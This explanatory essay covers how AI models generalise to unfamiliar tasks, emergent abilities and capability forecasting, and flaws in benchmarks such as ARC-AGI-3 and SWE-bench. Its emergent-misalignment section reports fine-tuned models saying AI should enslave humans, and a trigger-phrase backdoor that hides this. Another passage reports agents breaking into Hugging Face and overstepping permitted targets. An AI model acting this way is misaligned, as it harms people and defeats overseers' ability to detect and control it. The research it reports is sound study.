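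The researchers trained language models from scratch on an artificial task, transforming strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, which turns CODE into PBQR. Another shifts every letter one position to the right and moves the last letter to the front, which turns CODE into ECOD. The training examples showed two operations applied in a row, including the intermediate result.

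The model was right every time on combinations of operations it had seen in training. Its success rate fell to about 1% or less when the same operations appeared in a new combination. Models trained on strings of one length also failed on longer and shorter strings. The paper calls chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. However, a few examples of a new combination were enough to restore good performance.

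The results may not generalize, because the models were tiny and their training data extremely narrow. The main experiments used a four-layer transformer with a hidden vector of 32 numbers, compared with thousands in large commercial models. A model trained on only a few combinations of two operations is unlikely to learn how to combine operations in general, but one trained on thousands of procedures might.

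Wang and colleagues' experiments with invented algebras used much larger, pretrained models, which could sometimes combine operations they had practised only separately. The models in the two studies differ in both size and breadth of training data, so we can't say which matters more. But the contrast suggests that the small models' failure is not a general property of next-token training.

### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

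*OMEGA* (2025) tests pretrained models on mathematics and sorts the unfamiliar problems using Boden's three kinds of creativity. Exploratory generalisation means applying a known method to a harder problem of the same type. Compositional generalisation means combining methods learned separately. For example, the benchmark pairs finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials with finding a polynomial's roots. A solver can find where x² − 3x + 2 and x² − 5x + 6 are both zero by working out their greatest common divisor, x − 2, which has the root 2.

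Transformative generalisation requires giving up the method that worked in training. In one training problem, the solver must count the different five-letter words that can be formed from three Cs, two As and two Ts. It can list the six possible mixtures of letters, count the arrangements of each and add them up, which gives 130. The test problems need a cleverer approach, such as working backwards. As a simple example, counting the ten-letter strings of C, A and T that contain at least one C takes ten steps if done case by case. It takes only one step to subtract the strings without a C from the total, which gives 3^10 − 2^10 = 58,025.

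The researchers trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the familiar problems and then tested them on the unfamiliar ones. The models improved notably on exploratory problems, much less on compositional ones, and hardly at all on transformative ones.

This test is more realistic than the letter strings, and it shows that training a model on one method doesn't automatically make it look for a better one. But "transformative" means much less here than it does in Boden's work. Counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them is a standard technique that was almost certainly in the models' pretraining data, so the test problems were out-of-distribution only relative to the later training. The failure therefore looks more like not choosing a known strategy than being unable to go beyond everything in the data. The models date from 2025, so the results don't show how often current models fail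 this way.

### Problems without an answer

Testers who can't see the training data can at least write new questions. For *Soohak* (2026), 64 mathematicians wrote 439 problems from scratch. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems*, contributors had to confirm they had worked without AI help, and the organisers are withholding the full set until the end of 2026 to keep it out of training data.

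On the 340 hardest problems with answers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.4%, GPT-5 26.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 10.4%. Of these problems, 124 were not solved by any model. These scores are a poor guide to the systems behind the later mathematical results. They also don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because a model can fail simply because a problem is difficult. People also found the problems difficult. On a selection of 79 problems, 25 human participants together solved 51%, though they had only four and a half hours, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 61%.

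The other 99 problems contain contradictions or lack a necessary assumption, and a model earns credit only if it identifies the flaw. GLM-5 did best, identifying the flaw in just under half of them, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The Qwen3 models did so in less than 3%. Larger models and longer reasoning raised scores almost steadily on the solvable problems but had no comparable effect on the flawed ones, so these failures don't seem to come from a lack of general mathematical skill.

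Models probably fail to reject flawed problems because almost every exercise in a textbook or competition has an answer. Reinforcement learning against an answer key could make this worse, since a model that calls a problem flawed gets no reward if the key contains a number. If so, the flawed problems are ordinary in topic and format and unfamiliar only in the response they require. *Soohak* describes refusal as something developers don't yet train for directly, so the weakness may be fixable.

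### Narrow training with broad effects

Unfamiliar inputs can also reveal behaviour that nobody intended to teach. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small specialised dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. In each, a user asked for code and received code with a security flaw that the reply did not mention.

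Betley and colleagues then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended dangerous actions or said AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or otherwise contrary to what its developers wanted. The original GPT-4o gave none. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

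Their control experiments narrowed down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code alone was not responsible. Fine-tuning on equally insecure code also did not produce it when the user had an innocent reason for requesting the code, a computer security class. In another experiment, the researchers included a trigger phrase whenever the training code was insecure. That model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

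One explanation is that the model learned from its pretraining data to write like many kinds of people. Somebody who secretly hands over unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways, so fine-tuning on such code makes malicious text in general more likely. Researchers at OpenAI later found evidence for this when they identified a pattern of activity inside the network that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

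The fine-tuning data underspecify the model's behaviour, because they fit both a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless and a model that is malicious in general. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used bad medical advice instead of code and showed that training can produce the narrow version if it also penalises changes in behaviour on other topics. Without the penalty, training tended to produce the broad version, which fitted the data more efficiently.

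Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changed the learning schedule to try to improve broad alignment scores, but found no strong run that did so while fitting the narrow data equally well. They also examined why some questions drew many bad answers and others few, and found that the network's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. The changes that fine-tuning made to this activity overlapped to a moderate or high degree between training prompts and unrelated test questions, as we would expect if training had altered something that both kinds of prompt use.

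The broad effect surprised people, but it wasn't arbitrary, and a tester with access to the original model might have foreseen some of it. The answers were more unexpected than novel. Stories about AI that wants to enslave humanity are common, and the model's training data presumably included many of them, but nobody had predicted that training it on examples of bad code would produce such answers.

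### Whether written rules limit outputs

Developers write down how their models should behave in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. They can use these rules during training to decide which answers to reward, or put them in the prompt. Either way, the rules change how likely outputs are without setting any probability to zero.

Emergent misalignment shows how easily other training can undo that influence. GPT-4o began giving harmful answers after training on 6,000 coding examples, although OpenAI had trained it not to and none of the examples told it to. The wording of a request can also matter a great deal. In the security-class experiment, stating a reason for the request was enough to prevent the misalignment.

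After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If the test conditions were the same, the restriction was equally clear to both models and the difference came from their training.

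Even a perfect score on such a test doesn't prove that the model can't violate the restriction. After 100 independent runs with no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3%. The result also applies only to situations like those in the test, which may not include the ones that matter later.

Written rules are therefore better understood as a description of what developers want training to achieve. Software outside the model can impose a stricter limit. For example, a firewall that allows only approved addresses will block requests to any other address, whatever the model writes, provided that the firewall has no flaws.

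### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is designed to test current models on unfamiliar tasks. It consists of 135 simple turn-based games from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks. The player receives no instructions and has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no prior knowledge of the games solved all of them.

Most of the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark are secret, whereas the earlier ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the private games are much harder than the public ones and intentionally out-of-distribution relative to them. Commercial models play a semi-private set, which has a small risk of leaking because the games must pass through the companies' servers.

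The score depends on how efficiently a model plays. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level as

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level, not 10%. A model that finishes every level with 26% more actions than the baseline scores about 63%, so a low score doesn't always mean the model solved few games. The baseline at launch was demanding because it came from the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

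When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%. An April revision of the paper replaced this with a best score of 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% took six months, and the scores are comparable because ARC Prize measured them all with its standard harness.

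Astra also scored 99.9%, but with the Provider Adapter harness instead of the standard one. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history (compaction) instead of cutting off its oldest part. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

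| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. It also reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort in the standard harness.

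The gap shows that Astra could work out nearly all the games and that much of its trouble with the standard harness came from losing track of what it had learned. OpenAI had already found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and turned on compaction. Without these settings, the model had to work out the game again after every action. The 38.3% is not comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, which came from the semi-private games.

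OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available. The standard harness's format is therefore out-of-distribution for those models, and the games' content is supposed to be as well, so either could cause a low score. The adapter largely removes the format difference, which makes it the better test of whether Astra can handle unfamiliar games. The standard harness is still better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it.

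Whether the adapter counts as outside help depends on what it contains. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. An earlier experiment shows why he rejects the latter. With a harness hand-built for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

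With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Its notes included a shorthand it made up while playing, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of moves. The specific notation is probably new, though people have long recorded games in symbols. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for individual games, including one that found routes through a maze and another that predicted the movements of patrols.

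ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from the public ones, but they may still resemble a newer model's training data. Companies have known the format since March and can make thousands of similar games for reinforcement learning without seeing the private ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on genre-specific data, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

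No similar comparison resolves this question for Astra. ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not call the model a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained on. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. That would be a striking case of generalisation to new tasks, but only someone with access to the training data could check how closely those tasks resemble the ones the model was trained on.

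## Whether new abilities can be predicted from earlier scores

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. A tester could not have predicted this from the earlier scores, which were near zero and showed no trend to extrapolate. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps come from sudden changes in the models or from the way testers score them. If the scoring causes the jumps, a better measure might give some warning.

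### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance, so the rise could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples and measured scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

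| Ability | Smallest model that showed it | Training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding eight-digit numbers better by writing out the steps, after fine-tuning | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving word problems better by reasoning step by step | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher, 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
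| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The word-meaning test shows how people can misread flat scores. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance with GPT-3's general design and about eight times the compute, so the earlier result reflected scale rather than a limit set by the specification.

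Wei and colleagues say that better training data might lower these thresholds. Some jumps in performance also have little to do with scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. Someone forecasting scores from model size would have missed this improvement, because it came from a change in prompting.

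### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. A model may improve steadily, but if a test gives no credit for nearly correct answers, its score stays low until the improvement is almost complete. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reduces the argument to a metric of the form xⁿ. If an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right independently with probability x, and the test requires all ten, the model scores x¹⁰ on average.

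| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

From each row to the next, accuracy per token rises by 0.15 and the average answer has 1.5 fewer wrong tokens. The share of fully correct answers barely changes at first, then rises from 11% to 60%. The jump looks even sharper on a small test, because when only 0.1% of answers are fully correct, the test will usually include none of them.

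Hong and Hong (2025) report in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found mostly smooth curves when they plotted the same results with continuous metrics. Schaeffer et al. also accepted that some jumps could be genuine.

Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem in 2022. On six of their emergent tasks, small models gradually gave the right answers more probability while their scores stayed close to chance. But they thought scoring could at best partly explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label rather than get a long answer entirely right.

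A weaker version of the argument applies to those tasks. If the correct option's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.36 while the most probable wrong option stays at 0.33, the score for that question changes from 0 to 1. But over hundreds of questions, these changes should happen at different times, so the total should rise gradually. The total jumps only if many questions change together, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

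### Thresholds in pretraining loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. Size is a poor guide, since LLaMA-13B outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU despite being trained with less compute. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then tested them on 12 datasets.

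Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues tested whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the threshold by measuring the probability that models assigned to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. This probability stayed flat until the same threshold and then rose. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. This score improved even before the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer's view.

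That early improvement needn't mean that the models had learned any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, because it scores 0 when it is right, a quarter of the time, and 2 when it is wrong. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without getting better at picking the right answer.

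Once a developer has seen one model cross the threshold, they can estimate in advance when another model's loss will reach the same value. But someone has to observe the first crossing, because the threshold of 2.2 could not be predicted from the flat MMLU scores. That number also applies only to similar training text split into tokens in the same way.

### Sudden changes within a training run

The loss curve of a single training run usually falls smoothly too. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that this smoothness comes from averaging. If a model learns a thousand things abruptly, each at a different time, the loss averaged over all of them still falls smoothly.

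They trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. To separate what it was learning, they chose a set of directions in the space of its parameters and estimated how much movement in each direction changed the loss on each example:

change in loss ≈ Σ (slope of the loss along a direction) × (distance moved along it)

The researchers added a correction for curvature, then grouped examples whose curves changed at similar times. Grouping by the ordinary loss distinguished the digit positions but did not isolate carrying, the step in which 7 + 8 leaves a 5 and passes a 1 to the next column. At most 51% of the examples in any of those groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in one group formed from the separated curves. About a third of the groups formed from the separated curves changed abruptly after the overall loss had flattened, while none of the ordinary-loss groups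 did. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia showed similar hidden changes for points of grammar.

This is evidence more about how models learn than about what testers would see. The ordinary loss on the carrying examples changed much less visibly than the separated curve, so a user watching the model's answers might not have noticed any sudden change.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did find sudden changes in output. They used Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from throughout training. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. In one test, the prompt contained a sequence of numbers followed by the start of the same sequence, and the model had to give the next number. The answer was a single token, so the argument about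 ten tokens doesn't apply.

The probability of the correct token stayed very small, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump depended on the seed. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten versions learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens influence each position. Shortly before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another to the item to be copied. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on a copy of the model saved just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The rest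 of the network had therefore learned most of what it needed before the model's output improved. This suggests that someone could look inside a model for early signs of a jump, but the researchers knew which patterns to impose only because a later copy had learned them.

### The same recipe with different luck

Most scaling graphs show only one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive, so they leave out the variation between runs of the same size. To study this variation, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that added the longer numbers well and one that did badly.

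A split like this can turn a gradual trend into a sudden one. Suppose failed runs score 0% and successful runs score 90%.

| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 18% | 0% |
| 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 80% | 72% | 90% |

Somebody who trains one model at each size will probably see a jump from 0% to 90%, even though the chance of success rises steadily. In the addition experiments, the average result and the share of successful runs mostly changed gradually, while the most common result jumped. Zhao and colleagues also found both a smooth curve and an abrupt one among models trained on the same data with different seeds.

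The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so Schaeffer's explanation doesn't account for the split. The results also count against the idea that an ability becomes possible only at the size where people first notice it, because a few runs succeeded in much smaller models. There was still a minimum size, since networks with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were.

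The evidence from larger models is less direct. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further. They repeated this with 80 different resets for each model. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training text, the smaller models' scores fell into two groups, while the larger models all scored around chance or better. These runs shared nearly all of their pretraining, and success mostly meant learning to answer in multiple-choice format, so the experiment doesn't establish how much luck affects a commercial model's important abilities.

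A developer who wants to forecast the next model's abilities therefore has to estimate both how well a successful run would do and how likely a run is to succeed. Developers can estimate that likelihood for small models by training them many times, but a company usually trains its largest model only once. According to D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification, ordinary held-out tests may also not show which kind of model that one run produced.

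### What a forecaster has to know in advance

Even if we knew that accuracy per token would rise smoothly to 0.95 next year, the forecast for a task would still depend on how many tokens have to be right. At that accuracy, a ten-token answer will be correct 60% of the time and a 100-token answer 0.6% of the time. If the model can notice and repair its mistakes, both figures are too low. Predicting task performance from a smooth measure requires a formula that links the two, and researchers have often found the formula after seeing the jump in scores. Wei and colleagues note this problem in their own data, where the steady improvement in loss did not let them predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply.

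Continuous measures also need an answer key, because a tester can't calculate how much probability a model gives to the right answer without knowing that answer. They therefore can't be used on unsolved problems, or on abilities that nobody has thought of and so nobody has written questions for.

When a computer can check answers, evaluators can detect rare successes without an answer key by sampling many attempts at each problem. If a model's success rate on a kind of problem rises from one in 100,000 attempts to one in 1,000, evaluators can see the trend long before the model usually succeeds on its first attempt. This can give early warning of new abilities in formal proof or coding, but it helps little with a scientific theory that takes years to test.

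### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI tries to get round the limits of single benchmarks by combining many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They took 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The formula resembles the one in item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The slope a is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because benchmarks share models, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test.

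The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on one that uses images. Still, the capability of the best models rose along a nearly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The fit uses neither dates nor training compute, so the method does not require a straight line.

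Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028, and it can now be tested against about a year of later results. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the paper's scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch's published index uses different units. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* list GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit on the paper's scale equals about 23 points on the index. At 0.55 units, or 12.7 points, a year, the best model should have reached about 164 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which is about three months ahead of the forecast. That is a good result for a straight line, though the conversion is rough and Epoch's tables differ slightly between editions.

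Predicting scores from the past trend was harder around April 2024. According to Epoch, the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after that month, about 90% faster than before. A forecaster who extended the older trend would have expected about eight points a year.

### METR's time horizons

METR summarises ability as a length of time. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, give the formula METR fits to each model's results:

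P(success) = σ(b × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a one-hour horizon then completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The horizons of successive leading models lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so METR reports how long they take to double. The doubling time depends on the start date chosen for the line. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The same table gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. After one more year of growth from that point, the three doubling times would give horizons of about 19, 37 and 92 hours.

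| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast after one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

In March 2026, METR corrected its modelling, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. On the fastest line, a 20% cut delays when models reach any given horizon by about a month, so the choice of starting year matters far more. If the correction lowers only the recent values, it also lengthens the doubling time slightly. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into a horizon implies a doubling time of about four months, although they give five in their main text.

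The forecasts separate at about the length where METR's measurements become unreliable. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and found a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a horizon, testers need enough tasks that the model fails about half the time, and METR has too few that are long enough. METR's later figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is disputed for a different reason, related to scoring. The 16-hour result already counts against the slowest forecast, which doesn't reach 16 hours until about ten months after Opus 4.5, but it doesn't show whether 37 or 92 hours is the better forecast.

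Changing the tasks can also change the trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new tasks. A doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new ones, so a doubling time of 100 days on the old tasks becomes 83 days on the new ones for the same models. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and the confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample of the evidence on AI progress came from this one METR programme, so they share any errors in its tasks.

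Ge and colleagues question whether the trend is exponential. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data, which then ran to November 2025, and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They wanted to show that the same data fit a curve that soon levels off, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they accept that exponential growth may continue.

Later models have ruled out that particular curve. An S-shaped curve of this kind reaches half its total height at its steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after the steepest point with a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January table, so the curve should level off at no more than about seven hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month in which Ge and colleagues published. The later models don't rule out their broader suggestion that progress might consist of several S-shaped curves, one for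 each new technique. In that case the trend will last only as long as people keep finding new techniques, and no data can establish that they will.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

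The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. The original 5% may be too low, because some correct early answers may have been marked wrong using a faulty key. Even if the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors and the early model had solved all of those without getting credit, which is very unlikely, its score would have been under 50%, so the corrections can't account for most of the rise.

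This rise happened while the capability index climbed steadily. Ho and colleagues' formula shows how both can happen. Suppose a model starts at 5% on a benchmark and capability grows by 0.55 units a year for 14 months.

| Slope of the benchmark (a) | Score after 14 months |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 97% |

In July 2025 nobody could have known which row applied to Tier 4, because the slope can be measured only once models start to solve a good share of the problems. Ho and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2025, warning that their fit probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because nearly all the models were still near the bottom of the curve. Tier 4 scores may also have risen quickly because developers concentrated on mathematics, and if so, the index's single number would have underestimated progress there.

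### Wrong dates and missing questions

Expert surveys have tended to err in the same direction as these benchmark forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong prediction records on many subjects). Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute's longer-term forecasts can't be scored yet. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since a system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

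A forecaster who predicted that models would saturate Tier 4 in 2030 would have been wrong about the date. The problems already existed and everyone knew what a solution would look like, so the only uncertainty was when a model would produce one. Better trend data can reduce errors like this, as suggested by the capability index's forecast, which was off by three months.

Predicting when AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, is also a question about a date, but it is harder to score. A mathematician and a model produced the Riemann proof together, so forecasters need to state in advance how much human help they allow. One success is also weak evidence of who forecasts well. If one forecaster had given the proof a 10% chance and another 40%, the result would favour the second by a factor of four, and a few other questions could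 easily reverse that lead.

Trend lines are much less useful for abilities and behaviors that nobody has thought to test for, such as the emergent misalignment and reoffending prediction described in earlier sections. More generally, Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that we probably don't know the full range of tasks that language models can perform when given a few examples.

A forecaster's accuracy score leaves out such cases because it covers only the questions somebody wrote down. Someone could have an excellent record of predicting benchmark dates and still fail to foresee the ability that matters most. To measure such errors, researchers would have to collect the important abilities and failures that people discovered after a model's release and check how many anyone had listed beforehand.

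## How tests handle answers their authors did not foresee

Even someone who writes the right question may not think of every right answer. A scoring rule reflects its author's guess about what good and bad answers look like, so it may wrongly accept or reject an answer that the author did not foresee. Such an answer isn't necessarily novel, because what surprises a test's author may be common knowledge elsewhere.

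Suppose a model correctly solves a share p of the tasks, and the scoring rule rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share g of incorrect ones. Then

score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × g

If r is 15% and g is 5%, the errors affect weak and strong models differently.

| Tasks the model really solves | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 21% |
| 60% | 53% |
| 95% | 81% |

The errors nearly cancel out for the weakest model, but they lower the strongest model's score by 14 points, and even a perfect model would score only 85%. Scores can therefore level off while models are still improving.

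### Correct programs that failed

SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from open-source software projects. A model receives a user's report of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. The model passes only if its code satisfies tests that it cannot see. The project's developers wrote these tests only to check their own fix.

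OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every fault they found. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person.

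| Main fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests insist on details of the code that the description doesn't require | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

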